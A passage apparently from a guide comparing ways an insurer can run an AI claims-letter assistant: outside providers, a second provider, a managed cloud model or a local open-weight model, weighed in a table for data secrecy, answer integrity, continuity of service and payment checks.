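The insurer could use a strong outside model for ordinary claims and run a smaller open-weight model locally as the backup. During an outage, drafts might be slower or less polished, but no additional company would see the letters. The local model could also handle the most sensitive medical claims all year if it does well enough in tests. For a small insurer without the staff to maintain a local model, a second provider and handlers who can still work by hand are more realistic.

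None of these arrangements replaces the checks on payments. The table compares the options for the claims assistant.

| Option | Secrecy of the data | Integrity of the answer | Continued service | Limiting the actions that follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provider through an outside gateway | Both companies can read the letters | Either can alter an answer | Stops if either fails or withdraws | Depends on the insurer's payment checks |
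| The same, with strong contract terms | Fewer stored copies, if both companies comply | Better grounds for a complaint, but no proof | More time to prepare for planned changes | Same checks |
| Second provider on a separate route | One more company can read any letters it receives | The insurer can compare drafts, but they may differ for innocent reasons | Survives the failure of one provider | Same checks, tested with both models |
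| Managed model in the insurer's cloud account | No outside gateway; the cloud company can usually read the letters | The cloud company controls the software that runs the model | Depends on the cloud company and on continued permission to use the model | Same checks |
| Open-weight model on the insurer's machines | No model provider or gateway sees the letters; search queries still leave | The insurer controls the software but not the original training | No provider can switch it off; the insurer must handle its own failures | Same checks, with new tests for prompt injection |
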